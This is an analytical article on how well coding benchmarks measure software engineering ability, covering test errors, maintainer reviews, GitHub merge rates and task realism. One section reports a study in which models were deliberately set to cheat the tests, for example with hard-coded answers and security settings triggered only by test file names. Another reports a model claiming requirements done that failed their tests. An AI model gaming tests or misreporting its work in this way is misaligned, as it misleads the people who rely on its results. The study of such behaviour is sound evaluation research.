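The attempts on the two SWE-bench sets came from GPT-5.6 Sol, and those on DeepSWE came from several models. The DeepSWE figure is surprising because the benchmark's makers wrote its tests by hand to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from pull requests.

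Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, reached a very different result for DeepSWE. Rajan ran 1,344 passing patches from five leading models alongside the reference patches. In 542 cases (40 percent), the model's patch and the reference patch produced different results on something the instructions specify. Language models reviewed these differences in several rounds and confirmed only 12 patches (0.9 percent of the total) as wrong, which Rajan regards as a lower bound. The two studies used different attempts and rules, but Rajan's 40 percent is close to the 43.5 percent that Yao and colleagues report, so much of the disagreement may be about which differences matter. Language models decided that in both studies, and a panel of engineers reviewing the same patches could help settle it.

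Rajan's main experiment tested whether a model that is trying to cheat can get a wrong patch past the tests. The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, was given the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch. On 11 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks (22.4 percent), it produced a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference patch on at least one input. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did this on 57.8 percent of tasks on average. The figures drop to 8.2 and 21.8 percent if only differences on inputs that the issue describes are counted. One patch for Django, a toolkit for building websites, applied certain security settings only when the file names matched those in the test.

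Some papers still quote a higher estimate. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) uses the range from the first version of Rajan's audit, which reported that 25 to 28.5 percent of tasks accept a wrong solution. Rajan later compared the passing patches with the reference patches and found that on three of the 14 tasks, the attacker had submitted the correct fix. The sample is also narrow, since all 49 tasks come from two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

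These percentages describe tasks on which cheating is possible, but a model that is trying to solve the problem may never submit a patch that cheats. Rajan checked 134 public sets of results for an effect on ordinary scores. Systems had a pass rate 28.6 percentage points higher on the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap arose because the exploitable tasks were easier to pass by any means, and a modest effect remained after Rajan allowed for that.

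The repaired version of SWE-bench Pro still accepts some wrong patches. Rajan tested 100 of its tasks and found that 23 accepted a wrong patch. One patch was supposed to rewrite database queries but contained only a table of answers to the 16 queries in the tests. Dan and colleagues had discarded 33 tasks with insufficient tests, but their engineers generally did not write new tests. The repaired benchmark is therefore much better at accepting correct patches than at rejecting wrong ones.

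### What the errors do to a score

The two errors push the pass rate in opposite directions. Let *s* be the share of tasks that a model really solves, and let *a* and *b* again be the tests' rates of false positives and false negatives. The model's correct patches add (1 − *b*)*s* to its pass rate, and its wrong patches add *a*(1 − *s*). Therefore

observed pass rate = (1 − *b*)*s* + *a*(1 − *s*) = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*s*

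Suppose *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.1. The table gives results for three models, with the second and third columns as percentages of all tasks.

| Really solved | Correct patches that pass | Wrong patches that pass | Observed pass rate | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36% | 12% | 48% | 25% |
| 60% | 54% | 8% | 62% | 13% |
| 80% | 72% | 4% | 76% | 5% |

The scores of the last two models are close to their true solve rates, but 13 percent of the passes of the model that solves 60 percent are wrong, and the measured gap between the two models is 14 points instead of 20. The measured gap is always the real gap multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*, which is 0.7 here. The two errors cancel exactly when *s* equals *a*/(*a* + *b*), or 67 percent in this example, so models that solve less than that score too high and models that solve more score too low.

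Yao and colleagues found that 7.6 percent of the passes on SWE-bench Verified and 29.2 percent of those on SWE-bench Pro were wrong. To compare the tests themselves, we need *a*, the share of wrong attempts that they accept. If every failing attempt was really wrong, the tests accepted 61 of 256 wrong attempts on Verified and 219 of 930 on Pro. Both shares are about 24 percent, so Pro's tests don't appear to be much weaker. The same calculation gives 27 percent for DeepSWE. The passes on Pro are less trustworthy mainly because the model got more tasks wrong there. OpenAI's audits show that some failing attempts were probably correct, in which case the true values of *a* are somewhat higher.

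In practice, *a* also depends on the model. Claude 2 scored under 2 percent on the original SWE-bench, so its wrong patches almost always failed. If *a* were always 0.2, even a model that solved nothing would score 20 percent. A stronger model's wrong patches are more often nearly correct, which makes them harder for a few tests to detect.

Such differences can change the ranking. Suppose that *b* is 0.1 for two models, but *a* is 0.1 for the first and 0.3 for the second. If the first really solves 70 percent of the tasks and the second 65 percent, they will score 66 and 69 percent, and the worse model will rank higher. The drop from first to fifth place in the study by Yu and colleagues may be an example. Contamination can cause differences in *b*, which have a similar effect.

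Repeating the benchmark does not remove these errors. As Zhang points out, a test suite that accepts a wrong program will accept the same program every time. More attempts reduce the effect of luck, but the average score approaches the observed pass rate, not *s*. To get closer to *s*, somebody has to correct the tests or review the patches.

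## Would maintainers merge code that passes?

Stronger tests catch more wrong patches, but maintainers may still not want a patch that works. In a March 2026 study with maintainers, METR estimated how often this happens.

Four active maintainers took part, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). Their repositories supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 existing solutions to these tasks by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these, 265 had passed the hidden tests. METR used the other 31 to estimate how often good patches fail the tests, and in its main results it assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed.

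METR put each patch in a private copy of the repository on GitHub, restored to its state at the time of the issue. The maintainers accepted the patch or asked for changes, and gave their main reason. They did not know whether a person or a model had written it. METR also made allowances for the models by deleting leftover debugging files, and by telling the maintainers not to insist on new tests because nobody had prompted the models to write proper ones.

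### When reviewers reject human patches

METR mixed the reference patches for 47 randomly chosen tasks in with the other patches under review. The projects had merged all of these reference patches long before, but the reviewers accepted only 68 percent. Most of the disagreement was over finishing touches. On average, the reviewers rated these patches 90 percent of the way to mergeable, and they rated about 85 percent of them at least 80 percent of the way there.

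If maintainers reject about a third of the patches that their own projects once merged, even a model as good as the original developers would have a merge rate of about 68 percent. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a merge rate of 34 percent becomes an adjusted rate of 50 percent. The pass rates do not need this correction, because the reference patches pass the hidden tests by design.

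Averaged over the five models, the pass rate is 34.9 points above the merge rate before the adjustment and 24.2 points above it afterwards (standard error 2.7). Together these two gaps imply an average pass rate of about 57.6 percent and an unadjusted merge rate of about 22.7 percent:

57.6 − 22.7 = 34.9

57.6 − 22.7 / 0.68 = 57.6 − 33.4 = 24.2

On these averages, the reviewers accepted about 39 percent of the passing patches, or 58 percent after adjusting for how strictly they judged human work. The adjusted rejection rate is therefore 42 percent, which METR rounds to "roughly half".

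The adjustment assumes that reviewers reject good patches equally often, whoever wrote them. But some reviewers may have recognised a reference patch from their project's history and accepted it for that reason. If so, 68 percent is too high a baseline for unfamiliar patches, and the true gap is smaller than 24 points. The baseline also comes from a sample of only 47, so its margin of error runs from about 55 to 81 percent. That range would put the gap anywhere from 16 to 30 points, and METR's standard error does not include this uncertainty. Even a 16-point gap is large for anyone who reads a pass rate as the share of issues a model can resolve.

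### Why they turned patches down

Some rejected patches did not solve the reported problem, had bugs of their own, or broke code elsewhere in the project. The tests missed these faults, which better tests could in principle catch. Most of the other complaints were about code quality, such as patches that were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

The mix of reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. Claude Opus 4 hardly improved on the share of patches that maintainers accepted, but many tasks on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests now drew complaints only about quality. The merge rate does not capture that progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models,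 although it passed about as many tests as the best of them.

The study found a gap between the pass rate and the adjusted merge rate in all three repositories, but its evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. The merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5, so the data are compatible with no difference in trend. When METR kept only models that had led the field at their release, which excludes GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the merge rate rose faster than the pass rate.

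The review was also not fully realistic, because the maintainers could not use continuous integration, the automatic checks a project normally runs on every pull request. The models had only one attempt, without feedback, and METR expects that better prompting would remove many of the complaints. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, and its successors may do better.

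METR had tried a similar comparison in 2025 with 18 tasks and one model, using its own staff as reviewers. The human solutions to those tasks averaged more than 500 changed lines, against about 17 in the later study, so the results are not directly comparable. The gap may depend on the size of a change, since a 17-line patch gives a reviewer relatively little to object to, but the two studies do not show how.

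### Writing the reviewer's standard down

Having maintainers read every patch from every new model would be slow, and their verdicts would vary. For FrontierCode, a benchmark Cognition released in June 2026, Lu and colleagues had maintainers design tasks from their own repositories and write down in advance what a patch would need for them to accept it. This took more than 40 hours per task.

Each criterion is either blocking or non-blocking. Blocking criteria cover problems that would stop the merge, such as wrong behaviour, poor performance or changes to unrelated files. Non-blocking criteria cover qualities like readability, which a maintainer would prefer but might not insist on. A patch passes if it meets all the blocking criteria.

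Ordinary hidden tests check behaviour, and the project's own commands check that the software builds and follows its formatting rules. The other methods are less common:

- Tests of the model's tests. The grader runs the tests that the model wrote on the original, broken code, where they have to fail. A test that passes there cannot detect the bug. The check has a loophole, though: a test that calls a newly added function will fail on the old code whatever else it checks.
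- Limits on scope. The grader checks which files the patch changes and how many lines it adds. A language model can also check whether the changes stay within one part of a file.
- Judgement of quality. A language model reads the patch and scores it against a written question, for example about the design or the conventions of the codebase.
- Adapted tests. Where several designs are reasonable, a language model edits the reference tests, or the application code, so that names and error messages match the patch. This addresses the false negatives that come from guessing a function's name, but it also gives a language model a chance to make a mistake in the test itself.

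The task authors then test their own criteria by writing a deliberately lazy or incorrect solution to see whether it passes, and a valid but unusual one to see whether it fails. They also write four solutions of different quality to check that the scores differ as they should.

One task shows how demanding the result can be. It comes from a C++ tool called jsonschema, and it asks for a function named `LOG_WARNING()` to handle all of the program's warnings. The function should add the prefix `warning:` and print to standard error, the channel that programs use for messages about problems. Some warnings run over several lines, and the maintainer wants the whole message to go through the function:

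```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Use it with care.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and printed the rest directly:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Use it with care.\n";
```

(The messages here are invented.) Both versions print the same text to the same place, so a test of the output gives the same result for both. The difference would matter if somebody later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, because the first line of each warning would then go to the file while the rest still appeared on the screen. Opus 4.8's patch fails the maintainer's criterion, which is blocking, so it scores zero.

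It is fair to ask for a correction, because the instructions ask for all warning logs to go through the new function, and such a function is meant to let maintainers change every warning in one place. There is some case for the model's version, since the instructions also ask for the function wherever the code prints a message of the form `warning: <message>`, and the later lines have no such prefix. The score is harsher than the review would be, because a contributor could fix the fault in a minute, but the benchmark scores the patch the same as an empty one. METR's reviewers also had two choices, accept or request changes, but they could record that a patch was nearly ready.

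### What a FrontierCode score means

FrontierCode has a pass rate and a score, which are easy to confuse. The pass rate is the share of attempts that meet every blocking criterion. The score also depends on the rest of the rubric:

score = pass rate × average rubric mark of the passing patches

If a model passes 60 percent of its attempts and those patches earn 80 percent of the available marks on average, its score is 48 percent. The score can never exceed the pass rate, and the pass rate corresponds more closely to the share of patches a maintainer would merge. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, like most comparisons of models, charts only the score.

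At the launch, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score on all three sets of tasks: 13.4 percent on the 50 hardest, 34.3 percent on the 100 hardest and 51.8 percent on all 150. GPT-5.5 came second on the hardest set with 6.3 percent. Each score is an average over five attempts per task at the model's best-performing effort setting.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives later results on version 1.1, for the 100 hardest tasks, beside results on a new set.

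| Model | Score, version 1.1 | Score, version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

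By the formula above, Claude Opus 5.5 must have met all the blocking criteria in at least 54.6 percent of its attempts on version 1.1. The best score on the 100 hardest tasks had therefore risen by about 20 points since June, but the comparison is inexact because the version changed. For instance, version 1.1 gives zero to runs in which the model looked up a solution online.

Version 2.0 has 43 percent more blocking criteria than version 1.1, and its reference solutions change 89 percent more lines on average. Many of the added criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if the prompt reports a bug in one function and a similar function has the same bug, the model should find and fix both. The two leading models lost about 10 points on the new tasks and the other six lost between 19 and 27, which turned a small gap between the two groups into a large one. The size of a model's lead depends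 heavily on how demanding the benchmark's makers expect reviewers to be.

Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) promotes the company's own model using its score on version 1.1, so Cognition both runs the benchmark and competes on it. SWE-2 fell from third place on the old version to sixth on the new one. Kimi K3, the model from which Cognition built SWE-2, lost just as many points, so the drop is only weak evidence that SWE-2 was tuned to the older tasks. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, which also stops outsiders from checking individual verdicts.

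Lu and colleagues make an ambiguous claim about FrontierCode's accuracy. In their introduction, they say it has an 81 percent lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro. Later they say it makes 81 percent fewer misclassification errors than other leading benchmarks, counting both false positives and false negatives. The first claim does not imply the second, because a benchmark could accept far fewer bad patches and still reject just as many good ones.

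In 60 percent of the tasks in the first FrontierCode, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, as it does in 80 percent of those in version 2.0. Cognition says that its audits often found subtle edge cases in the merged code, and in one case a security vulnerability. Many of the merged patches would presumably fail FrontierCode's criteria. The benchmark measures whether a patch meets the standard a maintainer sets after more than 40 hours of thought, which is stricter than the one the same maintainer might apply in an ordinary review.

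### Requirements that a test can check

A rubric that a language model applies can be wrong or inconsistent. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by starting from reviewers' comments on real pull requests and using only the requirements that an ordinary test can check. In one pull request, a contributor to Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, had added a feature by changing a public format. The reviewer pointed out that this would break other people's programs and suggested adding a new parameter instead. A functional test can check that the feature works, and a separate constraint test can check that programs written for the old format still run.

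To avoid reusing the original pull requests, which a model might remember, the researchers had an AI agent find a similar situation in another repository, plant a bug there, and write a functional test, a constraint test and two repairs. One repair passes both tests, and the other fixes the bug but violates the constraint. Together they show that a patch can satisfy the constraint and that fixing the bug doesn't guarantee this. After automatic checks and a manual inspection, 303 tasks from 75 Python repositories remained.

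In the main experiment, the models received the reviewer's requirement in plain words along with the issue.

| Model | Repairs that pass the functional tests | Of these, violate the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 227 | 67 (29.5%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 202 | 72 (35.6%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 187 | 67 (35.8%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 15 (53.6%) |
| Total | 644 | 221 (34.3%) |

He and colleagues also ran the same tasks without showing the requirement. Their reported rates imply that the models produced 706 working repairs, of which 346 (49 percent) violated it. Stating the requirement therefore cut violations from about half of the working repairs to about a third. This supports METR's expectation that better prompting would help, but even GPT-5.5 ignored or misapplied nearly 30 percent of the requirements it was shown.

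All the models also fixed fewer bugs when given the extra instruction. GPT-5.4-mini fixed 61.7 percent with it and 71.6 percent without it. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so some of the difference may be chance. The extra instruction may also have led the models away from simpler repairs that would have worked.

One of the hardest requirements for the three stronger models was applying a fix beyond the single case in the issue, which is close to what Cognition calls thoroughness. They met it in only 46 to 63 percent of their working repairs, compared with 74 to 82 percent for distinguishing a missing value from an empty one.

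The overall 34 percent figure is not the share of ordinary patches that would fail a review. The researchers kept only tasks where a natural repair violates the requirement, which pushes the figure up. They also discarded reviewers' requests about naming, formatting and documentation, so a reviewer could still send back a patch that passes both tests.

### Merge rates on GitHub

*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduces AIDev, a dataset of about 456,000 real pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. Li and colleagues report that projects accepted 64 percent of pull requests from OpenAI Codex, 49 percent from Devin and 35 percent from GitHub Copilot, compared with 76.8 percent from people. They contrast these rates with scores above 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified, and Gorinova and colleagues repeat the comparison as evidence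 of a gap between benchmarks and practice.

The comparison does not work, for several reasons. The rates come from 7,122 pull requests in 856 popular repositories, a small part of the full dataset. Li and colleagues stopped collecting data in June 2025, only five weeks after Codex came out, when many pull requests were still waiting for a decision. Their acceptance rate includes these in the denominator, which treats them as rejections. The paper also breaks down the outcomes, so the undecided cases can be excluded, although the acceptance rates in that breakdown differ slightly from those above.

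| Author | Merged | Closed without merging | Undecided | Merged, as a share of decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 16.1% | 7.1% | 83% |
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 21.3% | 13.4% | 75% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 21.5% | 27.1% | 71% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 32.7% | 14.8% | 62% |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 32.1% | 29.7% | 54% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 48.4% | 2.7% | 50% |

Copilot has the lowest rate in the first column but overtakes Devin in the last. Later researchers usually drop the undecided cases, as *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) does. The choice of repositories also affects the rates. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) uses a later version of AIDev, with a lower popularity threshold and further filtering, and reports an acceptance rate of 69.3 percent overall and 68.0 percent for Copilot. The supposed gap between merge rates and benchmark scores almost disappears on that sample.

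A merge on GitHub may also involve little or no review. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that 57.7 percent of the merged agent pull requests in AIDev were merged within six minutes of opening, and that only 24.2 percent of all agent pull requests received a formal review. In the repositories Russo compared most closely, project owners or members had launched at least 43.8 percent of the agent pull requests. The developer who asked for such a patch is also likely to be the one who approves it, and may have read the code before opening the pull request or merged it unread. METR's reviewers, by contrast, did not know where a patch came from and had no stake in it.

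The tasks also differ. Developers choose what to hand to an agent, and they can ask for revisions before they merge. Documentation changes made up a fifth of Codex's pull requests, and 88.6 percent of them were accepted, whereas SWE-bench consists of code changes. Projects can also close a pull request for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as an automatic rule that removes old branches. Some of these differences raise the merge rate and others lower it, so it is unclear how it would compare with a pass rate on the same work.

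Merge rates also show no clear trend over time. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests by Claude, Copilot and Devin had higher merge rates in the fourth quarter than in the first, while those by Codex and Cursor had their lowest rates in the fourth.

These records do show how much the standard varies from project to project. Russo compared agent and human pull requests in the same 280 repositories. Rejection depended more on the repository for agents than for people, even after accounting for the size of the change and repository features such as popularity and language. Whether the developer who launched the agent belonged to the project explained only about a tenth of the variation between repositories in rejection rates for agents' work. Very few projects had a written policy on AI contributions, so Russo could not test whether such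 rules explain the rest. A company that wants to know how many of a model's patches it would merge will probably learn more from having its own engineers review a sample than from an average over other projects.

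## Do benchmark tasks resemble the job?

Even a benchmark with perfect grading would be a poor guide to professional work if its tasks were unlike the ones engineers do. The differences include how people phrase a request, whose code it concerns, how many colleagues have some of the information needed, and how long the code has to last. Researchers have recently tried to measure how much each difference matters.

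### What the tasks cover

Berndt and colleagues give broad labels to the abilities behind the scores, such as "software engineering capability" for DeepSWE and "software development capability" for SWE-bench Pro. In both benchmarks, a model has to produce a patch, and success at this does not establish that it can understand requirements, design a system's architecture, review code or maintain existing software.

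SWE-Atlas covers more of the job. Of its 284 tasks, 90 involve writing tests, 70 involve refactoring, and the other 124 are questions about a codebase. The questions are the only part that appears in any of the three developers' reports.

Benchmark makers also publish too little about their tasks for an employer to pick out the ones relevant to its work. Berndt and colleagues checked seven benchmarks and found that four state the programming language of each task and only two give any measure of difficulty. Terminal-Bench estimates how long an expert would need, while SWE-bench Pro marks some tasks as hard. Most benchmarks sort their tasks into categories, but not the same ones. SWE-Atlas sorts by activity and SWE-bench Pro by area of knowledge, such as databases. A team that mostly refactors Kotlin code therefore can't look up how models do on that kind of work across benchmarks.

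### Requests that leave things out

One task in SWE-bench Pro is to add Google Books as a data source for Open Library, an online book catalogue. The instructions are 6,008 characters long and mention about 39 names from the code. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) uses them as an example of over-specified instructions, to advertise a rival benchmark with more natural requests.

In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared benchmark problems with what developers type to coding agents. They took the opening requests from a public collection of sessions and removed conversation, pasted output and the like, which left 718. A language model then sorted the contents of each request by type. In 88 percent of the requests, the developer stated the problem and added at most incidental details such as a link or a date. Only 7 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench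 Pro were that sparse.

To measure the effect, the researchers rewrote 381 tasks from those two benchmarks to match real requests, but left the code and hidden tests unchanged. All seven models did worse, by 6.4 percentage points on average. Scores fell by 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 points on new features.

The informal style had little effect on the results when all the information was kept. Most of the loss on bug fixes came from omitting the behaviour the user wanted instead of the bug, which lowered scores by 8.0 points on average. Omitting the steps to reproduce the bug, the details of the user's system and the incidental information lowered them by 1.8 points in total. For new features, adding the reason for wanting them helped most.

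Some of this loss may again come from tests that accept only one of several reasonable fixes. A human engineer would also fail some of these tasks without a chance to ask questions.

Real users can add requirements by sending another message. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) reports that whole working sessions contain substantially more of the user's requirements than the opening message does, so a benchmark that uses only the first message understates how much users specify. The paper also introduces 242 tasks with descriptions drawn from whole sessions. The best combination of model and harness solved only 39.3 percent of them.

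The evidence that realistic requests change the ranking is weaker than the evidence for the drop. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, but the models originally in second to fifth place were within 1.7 points of one another. Kim and colleagues report a significant shift of 3.7 points between MiMo V2.5 Pro and Qwen3.7 Plus, whereas the averages in their results imply a shift of only 1.5 points. They also did not test the leading models of the time, which may be better at working out what a user wants.

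### Code inside a company

Most public benchmarks use open-source projects, but companies often have private code, internal tools and a vocabulary that outsiders don't know. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark called Harvest, built from such code at Meta. Each task comes from a session in which a developer asked an AI assistant for a change that Meta later merged. The benchmark undoes that change in the current codebase, gives the model the developer's original words, and runs tests that fail without the change.

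Harvest has 132 tasks, and the most common language is Hack, which Meta created. Refactoring and new features are the largest categories, and bug fixes make up a smaller share. Developers mention internal systems without explaining them, or ask the model to copy a pattern from elsewhere in the code. In one prompt, a developer asks the model to find every place that uses a certain type and add a new type by following an existing example. The changes are small, with a median of 39 lines in two files.

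Five models solved between 42.9 and 58.2 percent of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within about one percentage point of one another, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored clearly lower. Meta could use these results to rule out the two weaker models, but not to choose among the other three.

The scores look low considering how Meta chose the tasks. Each task came from a session in which an AI assistant wrote code that the developer kept. The researchers dropped changes that took more than one conversation, as well as requests that tests can't check, such as explanations of code or purely visual changes. AI had already helped complete every remaining task, yet the best model failed 42 percent of them. This may be because developers corrected the code before merging it, or because the tests reject other valid solutions. The code is confidential, so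 outsiders can't check either explanation.

*Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, 2026), which is unrelated to RealSWE, describes a smaller benchmark that also uses private company code. Specific Labs licensed codebases from other businesses and set tasks such as calculating taxes and migrating customers. Claude Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code harness had the best result, 38.8 percent. The benchmark has only ten tasks, so one task can change the score by up to ten points.

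Neither benchmark isolates the effect of working inside a company. Doing so would require having the same models attempt similar changes to public and private code, with equally good tests.

### Finding out from colleagues

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes a benchmark in which an agent joins a simulated company with 26 colleagues. The agent gets a short handoff note and must collect the requirements from colleagues and records, resolve contradictions, and write the code. There are 101 assignments, each in a different real repository. *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the requirements are spread across six colleagues on average, that the agent has eight hours, and that the reference solution typically adds almost 3,000 lines in 60 files.

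The two leading models passed about 63 percent of the fail-to-pass tests but completed fewer than 8 percent of the assignments. GPT-6 Astra completed eight, Claude Opus 5.5 completed seven, and none of the other nine models completed more than one.

Much of the gap between 63 and 8 percent arises because an assignment counts only if every test passes. If an assignment has *k* parts and a model gets each one right independently with probability *p*, it completes the whole assignment with probability *p*ᵏ.

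| Chance of getting each part right | 1 part | 5 parts | 10 parts | 20 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 79% | 79% | 31% | 9% | 1% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

A model that does 63 percent of the work correctly would therefore complete about a tenth of five-part assignments. The same happens on other benchmarks that require every part to be correct. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents averaged 78.1 percent on a set of payment tasks from Stripe, but only 29.4 percent of the runs passed every required check.

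A second experiment showed that all-or-nothing scoring does not fully explain the low completion rate. When GPT-6 Astra received all the requirements at the start, its share of passed tests rose to almost 79 percent. If its mistakes were spread at random over assignments with five parts, it should have completed about 31 of the 101 assignments, but it completed only eight. Most assignments must therefore contain something that the model gets wrong even when it has the full instructions.

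The tests could also be at fault. If one test in 50 wrongly rejected correct solutions, an assignment with 50 tests would have a 64 percent chance of including at least one such test. Even a model that solved every assignment correctly would then fail most of them.

But some of the failures do not depend on the tests, and a manager would notice them without running any code. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93 percent of its first questions to the right person but obtained only 64 percent of the requirements that colleagues held. It never followed up in 153 of the 450 cases in which a colleague asked it to wait, and in 49 runs it stopped while part of the assignment was still open.

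The simulation leaves out some of the help a new employee would get. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, plays all the colleagues. Real colleagues might volunteer information or remind the agent about an unfinished task, and a reviewer could return incomplete work with comments. But the reviewer would have to be thorough, because 255 of the 826 requirements that Opus 5.5 reported as done failed their tests.

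### Larger changes, and changes on top of changes

*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) sets tasks the size of a software release. The model receives the release notes for the next version of a Python library, plus any issues and pull requests they link to, and has to make all the changes at once. The reference patches average 610 lines in 21 files and are more than 18 times as long as those in the original SWE-bench. GPT-5.2 scored 72.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified but 22.9 percent on SWE-EVO.

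Size seems to be the main difficulty. About 64 percent of the 48 tasks went unsolved by any model, and those tasks averaged nearly 15 linked pull requests, compared with fewer than two for the easiest group. A typical task also has 874 tests, and a patch must pass all of them. Le and colleagues calculated a second score that gives partial credit as long as the patch breaks nothing that worked before. On that score, GPT-4.1's result in one harness rose only from 2.1 to 4.7 percent, so it was not close to finishing many tasks. The experiment also limited every model to about 100 steps, which may be too few for a change to 21 files.

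SWE-EVO measures how well a model makes one large change, whereas a professional codebase goes through hundreds of changes, each of which inherits the faults of earlier ones. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) tests this by having models try to resolve an issue in a codebase where either an agent or a person has resolved an earlier one. Across four benchmarks and four models, starting from the agent's code lowered the success rate more often than starting from human code, although the effect varied by model and type of task. Standard measures of code quality did not explain the difference well. The clearest warning sign was a subtle change in the program's behavior, which the tests for the first issue had presumably missed.

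Real projects involve many more than two steps. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) uses longer sequences and finds that quality problems accumulate as an agent keeps extending its own code. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) lists six other benchmarks built from sequences of related tasks, including SWE-Chain, in which each upgrade starts from the code produced by the previous one. None of these is among the nine benchmarks in the developers' reports.

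### The same model in a different harness

Le and colleagues ran every model in two public harnesses, OpenHands and SWE-agent, and the results also depended a lot on which one they used.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-EVO, OpenHands | SWE-EVO, SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.8% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| GLM-5 | 72.8% | 8.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | Not given | 4.2% | 39.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70.8% | 22.9% | 25.0% |
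| GPT-5.4 | Not given | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Le and colleagues name GPT-5.4 as the best model on SWE-EVO, at 25 percent, but both GLM models did much better when run in the SWE-agent harness. The choice of harness also changed how GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 ranked, though they had the same score on SWE-bench Verified. In SWE-agent, GLM-5 solved 18 of SWE-EVO's 48 tasks and GPT-5.2 solved 11. In the other harness, GLM-5 solved four and GPT-5.2 solved nine. With so few tasks, some of this could be chance, but GLM-4.7 solved two tasks in one harness and 19 in SWE-agent, a difference too large to be chance.

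In a similar case, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0 percent on Terminal-Bench with one harness and 79.8 percent with another. The better harness cut the failure rate by about half without any new training.

Jha and colleagues investigated the causes of such gaps by comparing two harnesses on Harvest. The more advanced one had about three times as many tools, including better ones for navigating code and finding errors, and it solved more tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 used 31 percent of its tool calls to search for files in the basic harness and 13 percent in the advanced one. The researchers then added files of conventions and other knowledge about the codebase, written by Meta's developers. These files raised the score by 6.4 points in the basic harness but did not help in the advanced one, where they mostly repeated what the tools already provided.

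The GLM results show that a better harness doesn't add the same number of points to every model, and *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* also found that the effect of a harness depends strongly on the model. A ranking of models in one harness therefore may not hold in another. Kim and colleagues ran all their models in one minimal harness with only a command line. This is a clean way to compare models, but few engineers work with such a bare tool. A company that has already chosen its tools would learn most from testing models repeatedly in those tools, since 22.8 percent of the combinations of task, model and harness in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks* gave inconsistent results over three runs.

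### Can a narrow test predict broad ability?

A test can predict who will do a job well without resembling the job. A driving test leaves out most of what drivers will meet, but it can still identify people who aren't ready for the road. Fixing issues in a benchmark might similarly predict engineering ability if it draws on skills that engineers use throughout their work, such as reading unfamiliar code and reasoning about causes.

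The results above give this reply some support. A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are, from 1 for identical orders to 0 for unrelated ones. For the fifteen models Le and colleagues tested that have scores on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-EVO, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks is about 0.79 in SWE-agent and 0.64 in OpenHands. For the seven models in RealSWE, the correlation between the original tasks and the realistic requests is about 0.89. Pass rates on the easier tasks greatly overestimated results on the harder ones, but they ranked the models fairly well.

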